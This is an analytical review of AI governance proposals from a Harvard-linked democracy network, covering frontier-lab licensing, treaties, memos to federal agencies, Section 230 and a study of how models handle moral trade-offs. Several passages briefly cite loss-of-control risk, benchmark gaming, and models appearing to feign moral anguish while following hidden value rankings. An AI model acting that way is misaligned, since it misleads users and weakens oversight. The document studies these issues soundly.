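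Allen and colleagues use the example of a system that helps judges decide on bail. If its training data reflect racial bias, its decisions will reinforce that bias, which is a capability risk. There is also an interaction risk: if judges hand over more and more of their authority to the system, the public may stop seeing the courts as legitimate. Better data would reduce the bias but would not stop judges from giving up authority. It might even lead them to give up more, because they would have more reason to defer to an accurate system. Laboratory tests of the software could reveal the bias, but detecting the judges' loss of authority would require observing the courts.

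The first category is less uniform than the second because it covers both flaws, such as bias, and dangerous skills, such as hacking. Developers can fix flaws by improving the system, but dangerous skills become more dangerous as the system improves, so regulators have to treat the two differently.

Allen and colleagues also distinguish harm to individuals from harm to organizations and societies. They trace the EU's approach to the rules for medical and behavioural research, which mainly protect the individual subject. Such rules can miss harm that is small for each person but large in total, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people see online.

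### Six tasks for government

The preprint groups its 16 recommendations under six tasks.

| Task | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Mitigate harm | Extend risk rules from individuals to society; give existing agencies new expertise; create a coordinating AI regulator |
| Master emergent capabilities | Oversee frontier labs and test for catastrophic risks; invest in public computing power |
| Block bad actors | Make AI systems easier to audit; share information across borders; improve security; build tools to authenticate content |
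| Steer toward public goods | Give opportunities as much attention as harms; fund research into them |
| Build human capital | Expect technical graduates to do national service; put people with ethics training on public AI teams |
| Strengthen democratic steering | Adopt ranked-choice or approval voting and nonpartisan primaries; fund digital tools for representation |

On the first task, Allen and colleagues start from the EU's AI Act, which mostly regulates uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. They find three gaps. The Act often overlooks harm from making AI, such as bad working conditions and climate damage. It fails to ban some dangerous uses, including certain kinds of facial recognition. And it has no strategy for new harms that may come with more powerful systems. They would leave most enforcement to existing agencies, since discrimination is already illegal whether or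 not a computer is involved. For low-risk products, they suggest an industry-funded certification board, whose list the new regulator would audit.

The third task fits poorly with Allen's other work. The Roadmap recommends redesigning "the digital ecosystem" to limit the production of synthetic content, with tools that authenticate real material or identify fakes. Allen and Weyl's essay had rejected reliance on detection and labels, which need near-universal adoption. Tools that prove a message is genuine avoid much of this problem because honest senders have a reason to use them, but the problem remains for tools that identify fakes.

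The public goods in the fourth task include personalized teaching, translation, drug development and "contextualization engines" that help people recognize fraud and misinformation. Allen and colleagues want public money to fund these goods where the market is unlikely to provide them.

All of this requires staff that governments do not have. Under the proposal, graduates of universities with many science and engineering students would be expected to do national service at some point in their careers. Gilbert + Tobin call the idea "perhaps a little wistful", and nothing in the proposal would make a graduate leave a well-paid job at an AI company. The demand for ethics training is easier to meet. Biden's order mentioned ethicists in its opening principles but left them out of its section on hiring.

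The sixth task addresses unaccountable agencies. Allen and colleagues argue that moving power from companies to agencies achieves little unless the public controls the agencies. They recommend ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates and votes for eliminated candidates pass to the next choice, and approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. Both systems give candidates some reason to stay on good terms with their rivals' supporters, which might make flooding a campaign with AI-made attacks less worthwhile. The evidence for this is thin. In their discussion, Allen and colleagues write that such reforms "might" help and that political scientists should keep studying them, but their list of recommendations calls for adopting the reforms without that caution.

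### Licensing the frontier labs

The second task includes the paper's strongest proposal, which is for the new regulator to license laboratories that research models "anticipated to introduce new capabilities". Licensed labs would have to meet standards for security and for continuous evaluation from training to deployment. The regulator would also set "gating criteria", the conditions for releasing a model with new capabilities. The Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security would run independent tests on public computers, so the government could check a company's claims without using the company's equipment.

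Allen and colleagues leave out important details, including who would anticipate the capabilities. Those that most need oversight may be ones that nobody expected. They describe the regulator in one place as free-standing and in another as the Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting American business. In the preprint's list of recommendations, they also call only for "oversight" of frontier labs and never mention licences.

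The proposal built on Biden's order, which required companies with enough computing power to register with the Commerce Department but not to obtain a licence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the month the journal version came out. In her 2026 interview with Gultasli, Allen said that the United States "doesn't have the capacity right now" to regulate AI companies. She called this a political problem specific to the country, and pointed to Europe's data protection law and AI Act as proof that democracies can regulate AI.

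A technical problem remains even where the politics are favourable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that a proposed federal framework depends on tests that do not exist. Experts have not agreed how to measure whether a model can improve itself or escape human control, or even how much it would help someone build a biological weapon. Under the framework, a federal body would develop the tests later, together with the companies it is supposed to measure. The Roadmap's gating criteria depend on the same tests. Until they exist, a licensing office would have to refuse models on weak grounds or approve them on the developer's word.

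The Institute also warns against overriding state AI laws before a federal system is working. The Roadmap does better on this point because it keeps state and federal agencies enforcing existing law while the new regulator is being set up.

Companies are willing to accept some federal scrutiny. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* asks for federal institutions that can evaluate frontier systems, identify emerging risks and inform decisions about governance. A licence is stronger, because the office that grants it can also refuse. For example, Anthropic chose who got Mythos early, but under the Roadmap a public regulator would have set the conditions for release. The regulator might have chosen the same corporations, but voters could have held someone responsible.

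The usual objection to licensing is that it protects companies that already have licences. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, recall the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often ends up serving the regulated industry, because a few large firms care more about the rules than millions of consumers do. *Society-oriented AI governance* adds that central coordination by government is slow and creates bottlenecks, and proposes that government work as an equal partner with other groups while keeping its regulatory authority. The Roadmap partly answers both points by spreading enforcement across many agencies and calling for public computing power and the use of anti-monopoly law. Still, large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and Microsoft is among the network's funders. Allen and colleagues should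 have discussed whom a licence would favour.

### Treaties and company boards

Domestic licences cannot constrain laboratories abroad, so Allen and colleagues propose a global accord. States would commit to no first use of generative foundation models against civilians or digital infrastructure, and to no unregulated open-source release of such models.

The roadmap suggests two existing international bodies as models for governing AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. An equivalent for AI would leave each state free to govern AI at home if it pledged not to use AI weapons in a first strike on another country's civilians or the infrastructure they depend on. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international policy on money laundering, and a similar body could set policy on AI for governments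 and companies.

The nuclear comparison is the weaker one. Inspectors can count and seal uranium, but anyone can copy a model in secret, and a victim may never prove who launched a cyberattack. The ban on unregulated open-source release also has to cover nearly every country, because a model that one country releases can be downloaded in all the others.

Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argues against any consolidation of global governance. He thinks only a network of many bodies can keep up with AI, and he would rather bring more countries and groups into the work on standards. His plan is reasonable for technical standards, and the FATF model is fairly close to it. The plan is less suited to a promise not to attack, because someone has to judge whether a state has broken that promise.

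Allen and colleagues also want AI companies to experiment with how they are governed. The upheaval on OpenAI's board in late 2023 convinced them that a lab struggles to serve both a nonprofit mission and investors who expect profits. They suggest seats for members of the public on company boards, citizens' assemblies that take part in decisions, and tax rules that hold nonprofit labs to their purpose.

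### Present harms and future risks

People who work on AI governance often focus either on harms that AI already causes, such as biased policing software, or on future catastrophes. Allen and colleagues call this division a "false dichotomy". They see it as an organizational problem, which governments can solve by having existing agencies handle present harms and the new regulator track emerging capabilities.

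The roadmap is right that the two jobs are compatible. A civil rights office can investigate a biased hiring tool while an energy laboratory tests a model for hacking skills. Giving the jobs to separate agencies also keeps one from crowding out the other, since a single office might drop its long-term work whenever a scandal broke. Officials can cooperate this way without first agreeing on which danger is worse.

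But someone still has to divide the budget. The Roadmap describes a shortage of technical staff in government, so the civil rights office cannot hire an engineer who is already testing frontier models. Suppose that one programme would certainly save 1,000 lives, and another would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a million people. The expected number of lives saved is the same, so some people would value the programmes equally. Others would prefer the certain benefit, and others would put the disaster first because a society might never recover from it. This disagreement is philosophical, and an organization chart doesn't show where someone settled it. In their work on scoring AI bills, Carvão and colleagues make the general point that policymakers weigh goals such as safety, civil rights and competition according to their own values.

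Some measures also reduce one kind of risk while increasing another. Open-source release lets outsiders study a model for bias, but it also gives criminals access to the model. Allen and colleagues oppose unregulated release, which requires a choice between allowing outside scrutiny and preventing misuse that a division of labour does not settle.

A future risk can also become a present one. In January 2024 the Roadmap warned that AI could help attackers find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, a power "previously available to nations only". About two years later, Anthropic held back Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. An agency that had left this danger to the long-term office would have had little time to prepare.

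Allen and colleagues are more dismissive of extreme risks than their proposals require. They write that some of the people who worry about these risks "have taken cues from science fiction", and that such assessments tend to favour "far-out and low likelihood" catastrophes. They give no estimate to support this, yet they want the government to test frontier models for catastrophic and existential dangers. The two positions can be consistent, just as people insure their homes against fires they do not expect. But "science fiction" was already a poor description in 2024. The year before, leading AI scientists and executives had signed a statement, quoted by Carvão and colleagues, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By June 2026, proposals for federal law included measures of self-improvement and loss of control. There are no agreed tests for either, so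 nobody can put a reliable number on these risks, and calling them unlikely requires as much evidence as calling them likely.

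## Advice to federal and state governments

Some of the Roadmap's material comes from advice the network had already sent to the White House. In May 2023 the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science office, issued a request for information, which is a call for public comment before an agency writes a plan or rule. The Federal Register's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists 29 questions for a planned national AI strategy, with answers due by 7 July. One question was whether the government could adopt forms of registration, certification or licensing used in other industries.

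### The 2023 memos and their hazard tiers

The network replied with three memos, on democracy, national security, and jobs and growth. According to the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality Comments to White House OSTP on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, the democracy memo covered how AI could help self-government and how it threatens democratic institutions. The national security memo proposed "hazard tiers" for different categories of AI and ways to organize regulation. New America, a Washington think tank, worked on the jobs and growth memo.

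The Ash Center's summary does not define the tiers, but the Roadmap contains a scale of risk that may be based on them. Like the EU, Allen and colleagues sort risks into levels from minimal to unacceptable, and a company's duties grow with the level. They then name three kinds of unacceptable risk, all of which nuclear weapons carry. A catastrophic risk threatens the structure and survival of a whole community, a genocidal risk those of a particular ethnic, religious or linguistic group, and an existential risk those of all humanity.

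These labels describe who would suffer, but not how likely the harm is. A regulator would need to know both, because almost any powerful general-purpose model could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe. Allen and colleagues want companies and regulators to work out together which technologies belong at each level. This would give companies a say in how heavily the government regulates them.

President Biden's executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, followed in October 2023. It opens by listing dangers that include fraud, disinformation, displaced workers and threats to national security. The overlap with the memos is not evidence that they influenced the order, since these were common worries and anyone could comment. Allen and colleagues thought the order had begun to address risks to people's wellbeing and to the economy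 but had overlooked risks to democratic and political stability, the subject of one of their memos.

In 2024 the network commented on draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal office that worked with companies and academics on AI standards. The draft advised developers on preventing misuse of powerful models. In the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality Public Comment on U.S. AI Safety Institute Guidance*, members praised the principle that developers should deal with risks before release. But they objected that the draft deferred too much to "developers' own risk thresholds", because market pressure leads many companies to underrate dangers to the public. They wanted developers to publish release criteria early in a project, with a "tripwire" that could block or reverse a release, and to report misuse to the authorities. They also noted that the draft said little about open-source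 models, for which advice on preventing theft is mostly irrelevant.

This is some of the network's most usable advice because companies could adopt most of it without a new law. But the guidance was voluntary, so they could have ignored it.

### A different approach to the Trump administration

In March 2025 the network responded to a request for ideas for the new administration's AI Action Plan. It began by praising President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI, and presented its proposals as ways to protect national security and keep the United States ahead of China. The response did not include the Roadmap's theory of human flourishing.

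The proposal to license frontier laboratories is also missing. The contributors asked the government only to "consider whether a regulatory framework is necessary", although they thought that some developers of high-risk applications should have to assess the risks and test their systems against attack. The omission looks more like a tactic than a change of mind, since Allen was still calling for federal licences later that year. However, she is not among the contributors named in the response, who are Hubbard, Stanger and Shlomit Wagman, a co-author of the Roadmap. The Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality Comments on White House OSTP AI Action Plan* states that the views are the authors' own. Leaving out a request that an administration is sure to refuse can be reasonable, but it makes the network's public record a poor guide to what its members think the government should do.

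The response is much stricter about international rules. Its contributors wanted the United States to lead an effort modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, as one of the Roadmap's proposals was, with baseline safety standards, independent audits, regular reporting and enforcement. Companies would have the same obligations everywhere, so none could escape them by moving abroad. But such standards work only if countries write them into their own laws, and the United States could hardly lead the system while exempting American companies. The proposal would therefore require much of the domestic regulation that the contributors were reluctant to request directly.

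They also made more modest requests, asking the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, hire more experts and buy its technology from several companies. They repeated the Roadmap's call for technical graduates to do national service, and added a proposal for a state and local works programme for people who lose their jobs to AI.

### Public AI

The response gives priority to public AI, meaning computing power, data or models that are publicly owned and democratically accountable. The contributors argued that public infrastructure would make the country less dependent on a few companies whose interests may conflict with the government's, and that it could serve needs those companies neglect. They described it as a complement to private development, not a replacement for the leading laboratories.

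But public ownership does not guarantee democratic control. That same spring, DOGE staff were gaining access to data across federal agencies, and the Allen Lab published a guide to what they were doing with it. A president who controls the agencies would also control any AI system they own. The contributors may have had this in mind when they wrote that using several suppliers would limit "the abuse of power", but they did not say who would supervise the public system.

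One way to reduce the danger is to build public AI in many places. According to the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, Alex Pascal, a senior fellow there, and Nathan Sanders have argued that states are well placed to lead. That would spread control more widely, though few states could afford to train a model that competes with the best private ones. They could more easily adapt existing models for public services.

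In its next submission, later that spring, the network answered a National Science Foundation request for ideas on a new national plan for AI research. It recommended that Congress give a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, which is meant to give more researchers access to the tools they need for AI work. A bill then before Congress, the CREATE AI Act, would have done so. The resource would help universities study AI independently, but it is a long way from a public alternative to commercial AI.

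The contributors also warned against judging AI only by technical benchmarks. They cited a review by the European Commission's research centre, which found that benchmarks often fail to measure what they are supposed to and that companies game them. They suggested certificates for particular competences, and regular checks on what happens after a system goes into use.

### What the government did

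In October 2024 a memorandum from President Biden gave the AI Safety Institute a formal charter and backed the research resource, according to Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024).

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its own plan, the *2025 AI Action Plan*. It says the private sector must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" and presents the repeal of Biden's order as a step towards that. The plan would steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, but leave states free to pass "prudent laws".

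The network's specific requests had mixed results. The AI Safety Institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a role more focused on national security and American competitiveness. The plan supported further work on the research resource. It was much less supportive of global rules, on the grounds that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation. None of these decisions shows that the network's comments had any effect, since the research resource, for example, already had many supporters.

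### The "Crocodile Tears" experiment

In its research-plan submission, the network also asked for public funding to study how AI systems reason about ethics, and cited a forthcoming experiment as evidence of the need. *Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025) reported that experiment, first as a working paper and later in the journal *AI and Ethics*. The paper is better described as work by the wider Allen Lab, because David Kidd and Andrei Stupu are not on the network's membership list.

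The researchers used a test that psychologists had already given to people. It has three kinds of trade-off. In a "taboo" trade-off, a sacred value such as workers' safety conflicts with a secular one such as profit. In a "routine" trade-off, both values are secular, as in a choice between higher pay and a shorter commute. In a "tragic" trade-off, both are sacred, as when the head of a company can afford to make a Chinese factory safer for its workers or to reduce its pollution, but not both.

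In April 2025 the researchers gave the test to four models, 15 times each. Every trial contained one choice of each kind. The models rated how difficult each choice was and marked their decision on a sliding scale. People usually find tragic choices hardest, then routine ones, then taboo ones.

| Model | Tragic: difficulty | Routine: difficulty | Taboo: difficulty | Trials in the human order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
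| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.60 | 5.61 | 2.06 | 1 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.20 | 5.42 | 2.93 | 5 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 5.37 | 4.88 | 2.62 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.60 | 3.80 | 1.60 | 5 of 15 |

All four models rated taboo choices as easy and picked the sacred value every time. On average, they rated tragic and routine choices as about equally hard, but the models differed so much that this average is not very informative. GPT-4o usually followed the human order, while Claude almost never did.

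In nearly 87% of the tragic trade-offs, the AI models favoured workers' safety over environmental protection or vocational training. In earlier research, people had split about evenly. The Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity* describes the models as "performing moral anguish" while they follow a hidden ranking of values. Hubbard and her co-authors think this could win users' trust under false pretences, and they want models to point out competing values instead of issuing confident recommendations.

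The experiment shows a consistent preference that users might not notice, but it is weaker evidence of false anguish. An even split among many people may reflect firm individual preferences, with half choosing safety and half the environment. Asking one model the same question 15 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly, and a thoughtful person would probably give the same answer most times. A person can also find a decision hard and still make it the same way each time, as a good judge might.

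The sliding-scale results also complicate the press release's claim that the models made "sweeping, decisive choices". The average was 1.48 for taboo trade-offs, where every model chose the sacred value, and 2.65 for tragic trade-offs, where two sacred values conflict. The models leaned less firmly towards one side in the tragic cases, which is roughly what one would hope.

The test covers only a few business scenarios, and the models it tested are now old. Hubbard and colleagues describe it as a baseline test of whether models notice sacred values at all, not as proof of full moral sensitivity. *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026), a news item from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, goes further and suggests that Isaac Asimov's fictional rule against harming humans may guide today's models. A preference for factory safety over cleaner air does little to establish this, since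 pollution also harms people.

In the Ash Center's *Q & A*, Hubbard says that AI could help people consider other perspectives and ask themselves better questions, as long as it adds to their moral reasoning rather than replacing it. This practical advice applies the network's old idea of complementarity to ethics, and it does not depend on the dispute about anguish.

### Section 230 and algorithmic amplification

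The research-plan submission also asked for money to prepare for the end of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Stanger, then the network's co-director, had worked with Audrey Tang and Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, on a proposal to replace the law. Their article, *Sunset and Renew*, argues that the law should protect human speech but not "algorithmic virality".

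Suppose someone posts a false accusation and a platform's software recommends it to a million people. Today the victim can sue the person who wrote the post, but usually not the platform. The proposal would still protect the platform from lawsuits for hosting the post, but not for recommending it. Companies would then have a reason to care about what they promote, and ordinary users could still speak without a platform's lawyers checking every post.

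The main objection is that hosting and promotion are hard to separate. A platform with millions of posts has to put them in some order, and even a search engine promotes some pages over others. Companies facing lawsuits might also stop recommending anything controversial, including accurate reports of wrongdoing by powerful people. Small platforms would struggle most with the legal costs. American law also often treats selecting and arranging other people's words as speech in its own right, as when a newspaper decides which letters to print.

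The constitutional point is less damaging than it first appears, because ending a special immunity would not ban recommendations, and platforms could still defend themselves under the First Amendment. Deciding which kinds of amplification should lose immunity is harder, and it affects tools that the network admires. Pol.is and Community Notes both use algorithms to make some people's statements more prominent than others. The network's submission tries to spare such tools by distinguishing "commercial" amplification from searches that users direct. But a company runs Community Notes, and courts would have to decide whether its motives were commercial or civic.

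### Utah's law on leaving a platform

The Utah Digital Choice Act addresses the power of social media companies by making it easier for people to leave their platforms. It requires the companies to let users take their personal data, including their connections, to another service, and to let services exchange information through open protocols. Someone could then try a new platform without losing touch with everyone on the old one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, sponsored the bill, and its supporters included Project Liberty. The legislature passed it in 2025, with its main requirements due to take effect in July 2026.

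The Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation contributed a public resource on the act. The Lab describes the law as bipartisan and says it gives users more choice and ownership while encouraging competition. The approach fits the network's ideas well because it spreads power without requiring officials to decide which posts deserve attention. It also avoids the hardest problem with the Section 230 proposal.

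Letting people move their data to a new company also raises a privacy problem, because a person's connections and conversations contain information about other people, who may not want it moved. The right to leave is also of little use without a good alternative, and Utah cannot make a rival platform succeed by requiring companies to let users take their data elsewhere.

### Local government and the 2026 midterms

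The wider Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation has also worked on how governments themselves use technology. *The Landscape of Digital Civic Infrastructure in Massachusetts*, its 2026 study, examines the tools that cities and towns use to involve residents, make decisions and deliver services. The Lab describes it as the first comprehensive analysis of the subject in the state. Before the study came out, the Lab and Harvard's Bloomberg Center for Cities held a workshop for technologists and local and state officials.

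Related publications deal with routine problems in local government. They have little to do with frontier AI, but towns can act on them without waiting for Congress. One brief recommends changes to the Massachusetts Open Meeting Law because officials now communicate through digital tools, and a companion guide explains how to use those tools legally. Another article considers what happens to local access channels, which often show public meetings, when households cancel the cable subscriptions that pay for them.

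The Lab reports that Engaged California is the country's first state-run public deliberation programme, and that a new law is meant to make it last. A legal basis makes the programme harder to drop than an AI company's voluntary consultation, but it would not require officials to follow the public's advice.

The Lab also followed the 2026 midterm elections. In March, its fellow Hillary Lehr convened 25 experts to map how voters experience voting. In late October, she published a field report on how campaigns were using AI, the policy questions this raised, and how voters were using language models. Voters' own use is easy to miss in a debate about deepfakes, but a voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate may be influenced without any campaign being involved. The report describes activity shortly before the vote, so it cannot show whether AI changed any result. After the election, the Lab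 published a brief on technology policy that draws on local ballot measures and the proposals of newly elected officials.
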